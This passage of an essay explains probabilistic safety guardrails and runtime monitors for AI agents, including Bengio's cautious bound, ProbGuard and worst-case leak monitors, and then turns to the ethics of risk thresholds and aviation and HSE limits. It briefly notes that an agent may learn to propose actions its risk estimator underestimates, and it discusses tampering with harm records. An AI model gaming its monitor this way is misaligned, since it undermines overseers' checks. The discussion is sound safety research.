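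w(τ*) · h(τ*) ≤ w(τ̃) · h(τ̃).

With enough i.i.d. data, the true theory τ* has the largest weight, so w(τ̃) ≤ w(τ*). It follows that h(τ*) ≤ h(τ̃), so the cautious theory τ̃ doesn't underestimate the harm. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

An agent's data are rarely i.i.d., because its actions affect what it observes and its policy changes as it learns. The other result drops this requirement. The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. It then takes the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories predicts. If

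α < δ · (prior weight of the true theory),

this figure is at least as high as the true probability of harm, for every action and at every moment of the run, with probability at least 1 − δ. The reason is that misleading data can reduce the true theory's weight only so far. The probability that it ever drops below δ times its prior weight is at most δ. As long as it stays above that level, the true theory remains in the set.

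Both results assume that the true theory is among those the system considers and has a prior weight above zero. The theories must also be countable, meaning that one could in principle number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.

### Three theories about one crossing

Suppose a robot is about to cross a street and has three theories about its situation:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Predicted probability of injury |
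|---|---|---|
| The street is quiet | 0.7 | 0.001 |
| The street is busy | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| The brakes are failing | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The weighted average of the predictions is 0.0007 + 0.002 + 0.03 = 0.0327.

When α is 0.15, the busy-street theory needs a weight of at least 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 and stays in the set. The failing-brakes theory needs at least 0.15 × 1 = 0.15 and drops out, so the cautious bound is 0.01. When α is 0.05, the failing-brakes theory needs a weight of at least 0.05, so it stays in and the bound rises to 0.3. The i.i.d. rule also gives 0.3, because that theory has the highest product of weight and harm probability.

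If the limit is 0.02, a robot that uses the average must not cross, but one that uses the cautious bound with α at 0.15 may. The cautious bound can be less strict than the average because at this α it leaves out the failing-brakes theory, while the average still gives that theory a tenth of the weight.

However, the guarantee is weak at that setting. If each theory started with a prior weight of one third, α = 0.15 requires δ to be above 0.45, so the theorem guarantees a valid bound with a probability of less than 55 percent. With α = 0.05, that probability is just under 85 percent. A 95 percent guarantee requires α below about 0.017.

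*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues for averaging over all plausible theories, so that a guardrail can reject an action that is dangerous under only some readings of the safety specification. The guardrail will reject the action only if the dangerous reading has enough weight. If failing brakes had a weight of 0.05 and the quiet street 0.75, the average would be about 0.018 and the robot could cross.

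If the weights are right, the average predicts the number of injuries over many such crossings better than the cautious bound does. The cautious bound is useful when the robot may have learned the wrong weights from its data. But it can stop the robot from doing anything useful if just one theory predicts a high risk of harm, even when that theory has a small weight.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a *bandit*, a toy problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses which arm of a slot machine to pull. This machine had ten arms, and the average reward of each depended on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones. The agent therefore had 1,024 possible lists, or theories, to consider. If a reward exceeded a certain level, the machine exploded and the episode ended, which the paper counts as a death. The most profitable arms were therefore also the most dangerous.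 Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

Each guardrail rejected any arm whose estimated probability of an explosion was above a threshold. The "cheating" guardrail used the true theory. With it, the agent almost never died when the threshold was low enough, but often died when it was 0.1, since a risk of up to 10 percent per step adds up over 25 steps. With the guardrail that used the average, the agent never died at low thresholds. At higher thresholds, it often died and generally earned less than with the cheating guardrail.

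The cautious bound's results depended heavily on α. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every arm, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few arms and the agent died often. Taking more risk earned more reward up to a point, but with a threshold of 0.1 the agent began to die too early to collect it. At values in between, the cautious bound performed much like the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the cautious bound to the average, apart from its guarantee.

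That guarantee requires a very small α. Each list started with a prior weight of 1 in 1,024, so 95 percent confidence requires an α below about 1 in 20,000. For an α above 1 in 1,024, the theorem gives no guarantee. With a large α, the bound held much more often in practice than the theorem guarantees. But for arms whose true risk was 50 percent, the estimate was usually too low with a large α. The good overall record came from the less dangerous arms, where an underestimate matters less. Anyone who tests a guardrail should therefore check its estimates for dangerous actions separately.

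### If the true theory is not on the list

The 1,024 theories in the bandit experiment included the true one by construction, but nobody can write out a list that is sure to contain the true theory for a robot in a city. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the bound, argues that this makes the guarantee circular, because confirming that the list contains an adequate theory of the world would require the same safety check that the bound was supposed to provide. The online forum LessWrong rejected the note as machine-written, so it carries no authority, but the gap it describes is real.

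The note also claims that the guarantee fails completely if the true theory is missing, which is a little too strong. Bengio and colleagues point out that, with i.i.d. data, the weights then concentrate on the theories that predict the observations best. But such a theory may predict ordinary traffic well and still be wrong about the rare situation in which a child gets hurt, so the harm bound no longer follows.

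Even a complete list does not settle whether H stands for harm or only for the record of harm. As long as the records are accurate, a theory about actual harm and a theory about recorded harm make the same predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If α is small enough, both are likely to stay in the set. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper.

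The other open problems are practical. The exact calculation was possible because there were only 1,024 theories. A real system would need a neural network to approximate the weights and to search for the plausible theory that predicts the highest risk of harm, while the agent waits. The network would make errors, and the agent may learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates. Bengio is somewhat optimistic because these approximations can improve with more computing power, even without more data.

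*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later proposal, changes what the guarantee covers. It describes a system that learns to predict events but gets no reward for what its predictions bring about. The system's guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it doesn't. If the probability of harm is 0.1 percent without the answer and 1 percent with it, the answer raises the odds about tenfold. This comparison keeps the guardrail from blocking a harmless answer just because the situation is already dangerous.

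The paper sets one threshold for each answer and another for the deployment as a whole. It proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that exceeds the overall threshold. It argues that serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates, and that nothing in training favours them. However, the guarantee defines safety by the best conclusions from the available data, which may differ from the true theory. It therefore doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data, which may be the main danger for a delivery robot.

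### Forecasts from recorded runs

ProbGuard, the monitor that Wang and colleagues built, uses recordings of the agent at work instead of a list of theories. Designers first choose a few yes-or-no questions about the agent's situation. For a household robot that cooks, they might ask whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for too long. The answers together define an *abstract state*, so three questions give at most eight states.

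ProbGuard then learns a Markov chain by counting how often the robot moved from one state to another. In the paper's example, the recordings contain 184 moves from the state "in the kitchen with the stove off". The robot turned the stove on in 31 of them, so this transition has a probability of about 17 percent. With counts alone, a transition that was never recorded would have a probability of 0, so ProbGuard adds 1 to the count of every transition that the designers consider possible. For example, if the robot left a state 30 times and could have moved to any of three others, a move it never made gets a probability of 1/33.

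While the agent works, ProbGuard uses a PCTL query to find the probability that the agent will never enter an unsafe state from its current state. It intervenes if this probability is below a chosen level θ, so the permitted risk ε is 1 − θ. In one example, θ is 0.9 and the probability of staying safe is 0.86, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the language model's prompt, with the rule at risk and the evidence, and the model plans again. ProbGuard can also halt the agent.

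Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated self-driving car in seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a breach of traffic law. With θ at 0.3, its warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead, and it raised no false alarms on safe drives. But at that setting the monitor gives no warning until the predicted risk exceeds 70 percent, which hardly anyone would accept as a limit on collisions. With θ at 0.7, the longest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario, compared with 75 percent of them at 0.5. Some of these alarms may have been reasonable, since a drive with a 40 percent risk of an accident usually ends safely.

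The household tests used an agent based on the language model GPT-4o-mini:

| Intervention | Permitted risk (1 − θ) | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the agent | 10% | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Halt the agent | 10% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Halt the agent | 30% | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt the agent | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt the agent | 70% | 29.17% | 48.96% |

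Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 percent and kept 80.4 percent of the baseline completion rate. (Dantas and colleagues mistakenly report 80.4 percent as the completion rate itself.) Halting at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60 percent, but the agent then completed only about one task in ten. Halting at a permitted risk of 70 percent let the agent complete about as many tasks as warnings did, but with twice as much unsafe behaviour, so warnings were the better choice at that completion rate. But they did not keep unsafe behaviour below the permitted 10 percent, probably because the agent still chose its own actions after reading them.

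The probabilities are uncertain because Wang and colleagues learned each model from only 30 runs. For the driving models, they calculate that it would take between 185 and 1,016 runs to guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, that the estimated probability is within 0.1 of the true one. That error is far too large for checking a limit of 1 percent. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the error, so reducing the error to 0.001 would take at least 1.8 million runs, not much less than the three million clean trips at the start of this section.

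More runs would not correct a poor choice of abstract states. Suppose one robot has left the kitchen to fetch salt and another to carry in the shopping. If no question covers the errand, both robots are in the same abstract state and have the same estimated risk, although one will be back much sooner. Wang and colleagues say that a main threat to their results is this assumption that the present state contains everything relevant about the past.

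### When uncertain facts may depend on each other

Whether an action is allowed can also depend on several uncertain facts. In an example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, a user sends an agent two messages about a company's unreleased revenue figures. A classifier gives the first a 0.45 probability of being sensitive and the second 0.25. The agent proposes to send both to an outside service, but the company forbids this if either message is sensitive.

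If each message has its own cut-off of 0.5, both count as harmless and the agent may send them. But the probability that at least one is sensitive is higher than either figure suggests. If the two are independent, it is

1 − 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.5875.

If the two items are never sensitive together, the probability that at least one is sensitive is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70, which is the worst case. The probability falls to 0.45 only if the first item is sensitive whenever the second is. A joint limit of 0.5 therefore blocks the action in the worst case and under independence, where the probability is about 0.59, while separate cut-offs for each item allow it.

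Usually nobody knows how such facts depend on each other, and assuming they are independent can be unsafe. Suppose a program that removes personal data fails 10 percent of the time, and the agent runs it twice on the same file. If the failures were independent, the probability that both runs fail would be 1 percent. But if the program fails because it doesn't recognise a certain kind of name, it will miss the name both times, and the probability is still 10 percent.

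Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore compute the highest risk that the separate probabilities allow under any dependence between the events. In another example, an agent tries to remove sensitive data from file A, combines the result with file B and sends everything to an outsider. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, the removal fails with probability 0.1, and file B is sensitive with probability 0.2. If these three events are independent, the risk of a leak is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272. In the worst case, the removal fails only when file A is sensitive and never when file B is, so the risk is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks risks of 0.3 or more would stop the agent only if it used the worst case.

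The exact calculation must consider every combination of true and false facts, and 30 facts have more than a billion combinations. The new method tracks only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts, which makes the problem small enough for a monitor to solve while the agent waits. This simplification can overestimate the worst-case risk but never underestimate it, so an action that passes is within the limit if the input probabilities are right.

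The tests used 197 sequences of computer commands from a benchmark called Intercode and 377 agent runs from another, ATBench. With a limit of 0.2 on Intercode, the new method blocked every action whose worst-case risk exceeded the limit and no others. A method that assumed independence blocked 60 percent of these actions, and separate cut-offs blocked 72 percent. Praline, an earlier method that allows for dependence, also blocked them all, but about 2 percent of its blocks were unnecessary. Praline took about 1 second per case on Intercode and 7.2 seconds on ATBench, compared with 0.2 and 0.3 seconds for the new method. On six tasks about leaks in cryptographic software, neither method made any errors, and Praline was faster.

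Assuming independence can also make a monitor too strict. When the researchers specified that sensitive files tend to occur together, the worst-case risk fell. The new method can use this information, and with a limit of 0.2, 2 percent of its blocks were unnecessary, compared with about 39 percent for the method that assumes independence.

These results show that the fast method closely matches the exact worst-case calculation, but not how many real leaks it would prevent, because the researchers generated the probabilities for the agent benchmarks at random and judged the fast method against the exact calculation. They also left out the larger cases, where that calculation was too slow. The method also assumes that attackers can't make the classifiers and other tools fail more often than they did in testing.

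Long runs are also a problem. If an agent merges 25 files, each with a 4 percent probability of being sensitive, the worst-case risk is 100 percent, although it would be 64 percent if the files were independent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can rise to 1 on long runs even when each probability is small. The monitor would then block everything or keep asking a person for approval. To avoid this, designers need evidence about how failures depend on each other, which requires more testing.

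### How rarely specifications contain a probability

Most research on the safety of language-model agents doesn't face these difficulties because it sets no probabilistic limit. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of such agents. Thirteen used temporal logic, usually to state what an agent must always or never do. Only ProbGuard used a probabilistic model as its formal basis. The survey lists probabilistic specification among ten open problems because language models behave randomly and rules without probabilities fit them poorly.

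The count is probably somewhat too low. When the researchers repeated their search, they found 11 relevant papers that the survey had missed. One of these describes AgentGuard, which learns an MDP of an agent's behaviour and checks probabilities while the agent runs. The researchers rate the evidence for ProbGuard's early warnings as "very low", the lowest grade on their scale, because it comes from a single study in two domains.

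## Can a probability threshold be morally justified?

A delivery company can set a yearly limit on injuries, derive a risk limit for each trip, and check that its robots comply. A pedestrian may still ask why the company is entitled to put her at any risk. If she has a right not to be injured by others, a one in a million chance of injury might also violate that right, or it might be too small to count. Robert Nozick (1974) asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* how likely a rights-violating harm must be for imposing the risk of it to violate the person's rights too.

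He considered a cut-off that falls as the harm gets worse. Under this rule, an act violates someone's rights if its expected harm to that person reaches a fixed value v. On the earlier scale of harm, a v of 1 unit puts the cut-off at 1 in 50 for a broken wrist and 1 in 10,000 for a death. But the choice of v needs a justification. In the natural-rights tradition, which holds that people have certain rights whatever the law says, stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. If losing a pin counts as a thousandth of a unit, v can't be higher than that, and the cut-off for a death drops to 1 in 10 million. Stealing something still smaller would also be a violation, so v has no natural minimum above zero.

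Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, grants that a small chance of a large harm need not have the same moral status as a small harm. But he thinks a theory that protects each person uncompromisingly contains nothing that would make some probabilities negligible, so a threshold would have to come from outside the theory.

A probability threshold would not be arbitrary merely because its justification came from outside the probability scale. Nozick suggested that the problem might be the question itself, because if we start with a continuous scale of probabilities and ask where to draw a line, every position except 0 and 1 will seem arbitrary. The alternative is to start from considerations "perpendicular" to probability. These might give a reason to choose one point on the scale, or they could provide a way to sort risky acts without drawing a line on it. Nozick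 knew of no satisfactory theory of either type, but philosophers have since proposed several.

### Low-risk Russian roulette

*Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (David McCarthy, 1997) uses the name *Risk Thesis* for the claim that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them, however small. Almost every activity infringes such a right. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (Martin Smith, 2024) gives the example of a man who makes toast and might start a fire that kills his neighbour. The probability is perhaps one in billions, and the neighbour surely has no right that he not make toast. The *High Risk Thesis* therefore limits the right to risks above some threshold, which makes it the moral counterpart of a specification with a fixed ε.

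Smith tests the High Risk Thesis with a milder form of the game that Shooter played on her sleeping housemate, Target. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 500,000. Shooter has 100,000 six-chamber revolvers with one bullet among them. She picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, aims at Target's head and pulls the trigger. The risk of death is 1 in 600,000, so according to the thesis she doesn't infringe Target's rights. Yet no amount of pleasure would justify the game, a bystander could use force to stop it, and a court could rightly punish her. Smith treats these three features, which making toast lacks, as signs that an act infringes someone's rights.

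Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because Shooter can add more revolvers. With a billion of them, the risk is 1 in 6 billion, which may be lower than the risk from the toaster. Any fixed number that permits toast will therefore permit some version of the game. (The High Risk Thesis also has trouble with acts that impose a tiny risk on each of a great many people, but that problem depends on whether risks to different people add up.)

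### Rights that small benefits can outweigh

McCarthy gives up the threshold and returns to the Risk Thesis. He avoids paralysis by denying that rights are absolute. Suppose someone suddenly needs a drug to survive, and the nearest supply belongs to someone away on holiday. Taking a little of it is permissible, although it infringes the owner's right and the taker then owes compensation. On his view, an infringement is permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right's holder.

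McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by its expected harm, so the benefit needed to justify a risk rises smoothly with that harm. The pleasure of a drive can justify a very small risk. Speeding normally brings too little benefit to justify its risk, but it may be permissible on the way to hospital with a badly injured passenger. In normal circumstances, no benefit could justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without their consent. McCarthy sees no need for a separate line between high and low risks, because weighing benefit against expected harm already distinguishes these cases.

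Critics complain that rights count for very little on McCarthy's view, since making toast infringes the neighbours' rights but wanting toast is reason enough to make it. Many philosophers think of rights as trumps that at least some ordinary reasons can never override. McCarthy answers that the critics' discomfort may be left over from the mistaken idea that rights are absolute. He also suspects that people take risks too lightly, including very small risks to very many people, and that recognising a right might correct this. The dispute matters less for a specification than for a theory of rights, since an engineer can assign a penalty to every risk, however small, without deciding whether it infringes a right.

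Russian roulette is a harder problem for McCarthy. He imagines driving in the country every Sunday for pleasure, which exposes Jones, who lives near the road, to a one in a million risk of death. Playing roulette on Jones with one bullet in a million chambers would carry the same risk and could give the same pleasure, yet many people would find it impermissible. McCarthy suggests that they object because the player intends the risk, whereas the driver merely foresees it.

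Smith offers two counterexamples. In the first, a man's toaster is broken, and someone offers to make him toast if he plays low-risk roulette on a sleeping person. He wants only the toast, but his act is hardly better than if he had played for fun. In the second, a man who doesn't want toast uses his toaster solely to put his neighbour at a tiny risk. His motive is nasty, but the neighbour would still go too far by breaking his fingers, or even by smashing the toaster.

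The first example is open to doubt. Smith holds that if the risk counts as intended when the man plays Russian roulette to win toast, it must also count as intended when he makes toast. But a toaster that could never start a fire would serve him just as well, whereas an unloaded gun might not win him the toast. The second example is more convincing. Using a toaster maliciously is still not as bad as firing the gun, so intention can't account for the whole difference. This helps inspectors, who can usually find out what an agent did more easily than why it did it.

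### Harm that would need explaining

Smith proposes a second measure of risk, based on how *abnormal* the harm would be. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it needs a special explanation beyond the act itself. If the toaster starts a fatal fire, people will ask whether the wiring was faulty, what caught light and why nobody put it out. If Shooter's gun goes off, no such questions arise, because the bullet had to be somewhere and the chamber under the hammer was as normal a place as any other. Similarly, no sequence of winning lottery numbers needs more explaining than another. Adding revolvers therefore lowers the probability of Target's death without making it any more abnormal.

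To make this precise, Smith ranks possible situations, giving the most normal ones rank 0, the next most normal rank 1, and so on. Let ab(X) be the rank of the most normal situation in which X is true. The abnormality of harm H, given an act a, is then

ab(H | a) = ab(H and a) − ab(a).

For roulette this is 0, however many revolvers there are, and for toast it is much higher. On Smith's view, people have a right that others not do anything for which this number is below some threshold t. He regards normalcy and probability as two legitimate measures of risk, and allows that people may have a right based on each. A specification that combined them would require

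P(H | I, a) ≤ ε and ab(H | a) ≥ t.

Smith tentatively suggests that normalcy matters because it affects responsibility. If the toaster kills the neighbour, part of the explanation is faults that the man neither knew about nor controlled. But if the gun kills Target, Shooter is fully responsible, however unlikely the death was.

Engineers might estimate abnormality roughly by counting the independent safeguards that would have to fail before anyone got hurt. Safeguards that share a cause of failure would count as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk gives the example of three safety valves that a single fire could destroy.

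A limit on abnormality cannot replace a limit on probability, because abnormality doesn't accumulate across risks. The event that one of two kinds of accident happens is only as abnormal as the more normal kind. A fleet could therefore cause hundreds of injuries a year, each with its own special explanation, and still satisfy the limit on abnormality. Smith accepts a result of this kind in one version of a pollution case, where no rights are infringed despite a 64 percent chance that somebody is harmed. *Privileged Worlds, Additivity and Maximal Risk* (Smith 2026), a later paper, argues that reinterpreting the theory can partly avoid the criticism that risks add up. Designers can avoid it more simply by also keeping the probability limit ε.

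Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson object to using abnormality to decide which risks people may ignore. Very high levels of radioactive radon in building materials are abnormal, but also the most dangerous. Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, replies that abnormality depends on whether an event would need explaining given the evidence. A high radon level wouldn't need explaining just because levels are low on average, but it would if those particular materials had tested clean. Similarly, a low accident rate would not make a robot's next collision abnormal, but a brake test it passed that morning might.

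Language-model agents are a difficult case for this rule because they usually draw each word of their output at random from a probability distribution. A destructive command with a one in a billion chance of coming up may be as normal an outcome as landing on the loaded chamber. Smith acknowledges that the assessment can depend on how much the description of an act includes. A filter that blocks the command would help however the act is described, because an accident would then also require an explanation of why the filter failed.

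Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, also sorts risks by kind. He starts from a right not to be exposed to relevant harm without sufficient reason and a limited right to do things that put others at risk. What he calls risks to freedom are those where a general ban would restrict people's lives too much. A general permission to impose risks to well-being would leave people too exposed, so imposing these requires a sufficient reason. An AI agent presumably can't appeal to its own freedom here, so any permission would have to rest on the freedom of the people it works for.

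### A threshold that moves with the stakes

Weighing risks against benefits leads to a threshold for a reason other than probability, as Nozick wanted. If an act brings a benefit B and causes a loss L with probability p, it is worth doing when

pL < B, or equivalently p < B/L.

The threshold is the break-even probability B/L. If a route saves £2 worth of time and an injury counts as a loss of £100,000, the threshold is 1 in 50,000. If the parcel is urgent and the route saves £50, the threshold rises to 1 in 2,000. If the accident would instead cause a death, counted as a loss of £2 million, the threshold for saving £2 falls to 1 in a million. Each threshold is justified in its own case, but no single value of ε fits all three.

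McCarthy's version is stricter because the good must *sufficiently* outweigh the burden, and he thinks this probably means the good must be much greater. The threshold becomes B/(kL), where k is the required ratio of benefit to expected loss. If k is 10, the first figure becomes 1 in 500,000. McCarthy leaves k largely to intuition, so choosing it brings back some of the arbitrariness of choosing ε.

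Hansson mainly objects that weighing ignores who gets the benefit and who bears the risk. A polluting factory in Sweden may bring the country economic benefits that outweigh the harm to health, while its neighbours bear all of the harm and get little of the benefit. He also describes a gas leak that a factory can stop by sending in its only repairman, who would have a 0.9 chance of dying. If the factory releases the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.001 chance of dying. Weighing requires sending him in, because 0.9 expected deaths are fewer than 10. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him in, out of fairness to the repairman and respect for his rights.

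One fix is to weigh each person's risk against their own benefit, as reviewers of medical trials commonly do. This protects the repairman and the factory's neighbours. But a pedestrian who gets nothing from a particular delivery has a B of 0, so her threshold is also 0 and the robot must stay in its garage.

Weighing can also go wrong when L is enormous. Smith borrows an example in which a shopper chooses between two supermarkets. The road to one passes diplomatic buildings, so driving there carries a slightly higher chance of colliding with an envoy's car, wrecking urgent negotiations and starting a nuclear war. The probability is minute, but the loss is so large that it could outweigh the difference in prices and distance. Smith concludes that people may ignore sufficiently abnormal risks, even terrible ones.

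Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, reject every rule that lets people ignore small risks. They argue that any such rule either requires people to ignore things they shouldn't, such as the sure death of a person, or cannot be used by people with ordinary limits on their time and information. A related objection is that an agent that ignores tiny risks has no reason to choose the safer of two otherwise equal options, such as two brake pads that differ only in that one fails in some very rare condition. Smith proposes breaking such ties by ordinary expected utility, which includes every risk. Designers can do the same with any ε by requiring the agent to take the safer of two permitted actions when they are otherwise equal.

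### Asking the people at risk

Consent can justify imposing a risk that the benefits don't justify. McCarthy uses consent to explain why researchers may expose a willing volunteer to radiation but not an unwilling one. He thinks people should normally ask for consent even when the benefit alone would justify the risk, unless asking would be too burdensome.

Requiring consent for every risk would make a town unliveable. Hansson points out that residents could veto each other's driving and coal fires. Also, no one can know in advance whom a robot will meet. Nozick considers cases in which identifying the potential victims would require a survey of the whole population, which would cost more than the benefit of the act.

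Some philosophers appeal instead to what people *would* agree to under fair conditions. Harsanyi used this kind of argument to defend maximising expected utility. John Rawls, starting from a similar choice, argued that people would make a society's worst position as good as possible. Hansson objects that people who follow different rules for risk may never agree on a threshold. If they all followed the same rule, that rule would justify the threshold and their agreement would add little.

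Actual consent works better when an agent endangers only a few people whom it can identify. If pⱼ is the risk to person j, the specification can require

pⱼ ≤ max(ε, cⱼ),

where cⱼ is the risk that person j has knowingly accepted. A patient who would rather be lifted by a care robot than stay in bed might accept a 1.4 percent chance of a fall over a year. The record should include the harm and the horizon as well as the number, since agreeing to one lift isn't agreeing to 1,460. The patient's consent doesn't cover a visitor whom the robot might knock over.

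### Trading risks

If a company can't ask everyone beforehand, it could pay them. Nozick discusses paying only those who get hurt and paying everyone who bears the risk. Paying everyone would be fairer but would cost far too much to administer. If an injury is valued at £100,000 and the risk is one in a million, the company would owe each pedestrian 10 pence per encounter, and would have to identify them all first.

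In a less expensive arrangement, each person accepts some danger from other people's activities in exchange for the freedom to pursue activities that endanger others. Nozick describes Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death in this way. Nozick objects that a child who dies from such a risk never receives a comparable benefit. The fact that every adult faced the same danger as a child does little to answer this objection.

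Hansson's proposal, which he set out in the encyclopedia's entry and earlier in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), begins with a right against risk that other considerations can override. Exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The trade may involve different kinds of risk and benefit, and the system may have to compensate people whom illness or disability puts at a disadvantage. If Bᵢⱼ is the benefit of activity i to person j, and pᵢⱼ and Lᵢⱼ are the probability and size of that person's loss, one way to write the condition is

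Σ Bᵢⱼ > Σ pᵢⱼ · Lᵢⱼ for every person j,

where each sum covers all the activities in the system. This avoids paralysis because a pedestrian who gains nothing from today's delivery may gain from tomorrow's, or from having fewer vans on her street.

An exchange of risks can be fair and still be dangerous. If everybody drives fast and gains from it, the exchange is reciprocal, although they might all gain more by driving slowly. Reciprocity therefore limits how a society distributes risks, but doesn't determine how much risk there should be. Delivery robots also make the exchange less equal than driving does. Drivers are exposed to one another, whereas a robot's owner can stay at home while the robot crosses the road. People too poor to order anything bear the risk without the benefit. A town could restore some balance by charging the company for each trip and spending the money on safer crossings.

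### Three trips under five rules

Suppose the harm of an injury is valued at £100,000 and a robot can make three kinds of trip. It can carry a snack through quiet streets, with a benefit of £2 and a 1 in 2 million risk of injuring someone. It can rush medicine through busy streets, with a benefit of £50 and a 1 in 50,000 risk. Or it can perform a stunt for an online audience, drawing a random number from 1 to 100 million and ramming the nearest pedestrian if one particular number comes up. The audience's enjoyment is worth 5 pence a trip.

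| Rule in the specification | Snack | Medicine | Stunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number: risk at most one in a million | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Ratio: risk below B/(10L) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Consent | Only if everyone at risk agrees | Only if everyone at risk agrees | Only if everyone at risk agrees |
| Reciprocity | Allowed if pedestrians gain from the service overall | Allowed if pedestrians gain from the service overall | Forbidden, since pedestrians gain nothing |
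| Kind of act: injury must be abnormal | Allowed | Allowed if the robot has passed its safety checks | Forbidden |

The fixed number forbids the most useful trip and allows the stunt, but an inspector can check it without knowing what a delivery is worth. Under the ratio rule, an owner, or an agent that estimates B itself, could get permission for a dangerous trip by exaggerating B. Designers can keep most of the advantages of both rules by giving the agent a fixed ε for each class of task, such as ordinary parcels or urgent medicine, calculated in advance as B/(kL). A pedestrian can examine and dispute the reason for such a threshold, though the threshold doesn't mark the point at which a risk begins to violate someone's rights.

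The stunt needs a separate prohibition because its risk is far below any ε that would let a robot leave the garage. A rule against plans in which injuring someone is one of the ordinary outcomes would exclude it, whatever the odds. The other trips still need a threshold, and to calculate one, somebody must decide how heavily to weigh an injury and how far the benefit must exceed the expected loss.

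## Where do the thresholds used in practice come from?

Regulators of aircraft, workplaces and nuclear power stations decided decades ago how much risk to allow, and published their reasons. They based these thresholds mostly on accident records and on what engineers could achieve at the time, and only partly on weighing benefits against expected losses.

### Aviation: one in a billion per flight hour

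In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an airliner's systems are safe enough. The manufacturer lists the ways in which those systems can fail, called failure conditions, and sorts them by their effects. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives a highest average probability for each level of severity:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
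|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 1 in a billion |

The last number goes back to Concorde, which British officials certified using a standard from the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. Concorde's systems should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every possible failure proved impractical, so the officials assumed that an aeroplane has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

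10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹.

One in a billion is thus the share of a risk budget given to a single failure condition. The first factor describes how often aeroplanes crashed at the time, the second is a rough estimate, and the third is an assumption that made the analysis manageable. None of them is evidence that passengers ought to accept the result. If an aeroplane had 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, the total risk could be ten times what the officials intended even if each condition met its limit. The FAA keeps the number because aircraft designed under these rules have had an acceptable safety record.

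No manufacturer could demonstrate such a low probability by flying, since that would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers calculate it with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of smaller failures that would lead to the catastrophe. Suppose the pilots lose control only if two independent hydraulic systems fail in the same hour, and each fails with probability 3 in 100,000. The probability that both fail is 9 in 10 billion, just under the limit. About 100,000 hours without a failure would support the figure for each system.

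Multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities is valid only if the systems are independent, so the FAA asks for a separate study of whether a fire, a burst tyre or a maintenance mistake could disable both. As a rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable. A calculated probability below one in a billion is also not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

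The FAA sets no numerical limit for some equipment, such as escape slides and emergency lighting, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine the probabilities. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

### British regulation: unacceptable, tolerable, broadly acceptable

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets thresholds for the risk to a person rather than the failure of a machine. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* divides a person's annual risk of death into three regions. Outside exceptional cases, a risk above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is unacceptable whatever the benefits. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both groups. Risks in between are tolerable if they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that further precautions would cost grossly more than they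 are worth.

The upper limits come from HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). HSE found that the highest risk large groups of British workers ordinarily accepted was around 1 in 1,000 a year. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. HSE then set the limit for the public ten times lower, at about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

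HSE compares its lower boundary, 1 in a million, with the risk of dying from any cause, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. Using electricity carries a risk of roughly 1 in a million but also saves many lives.

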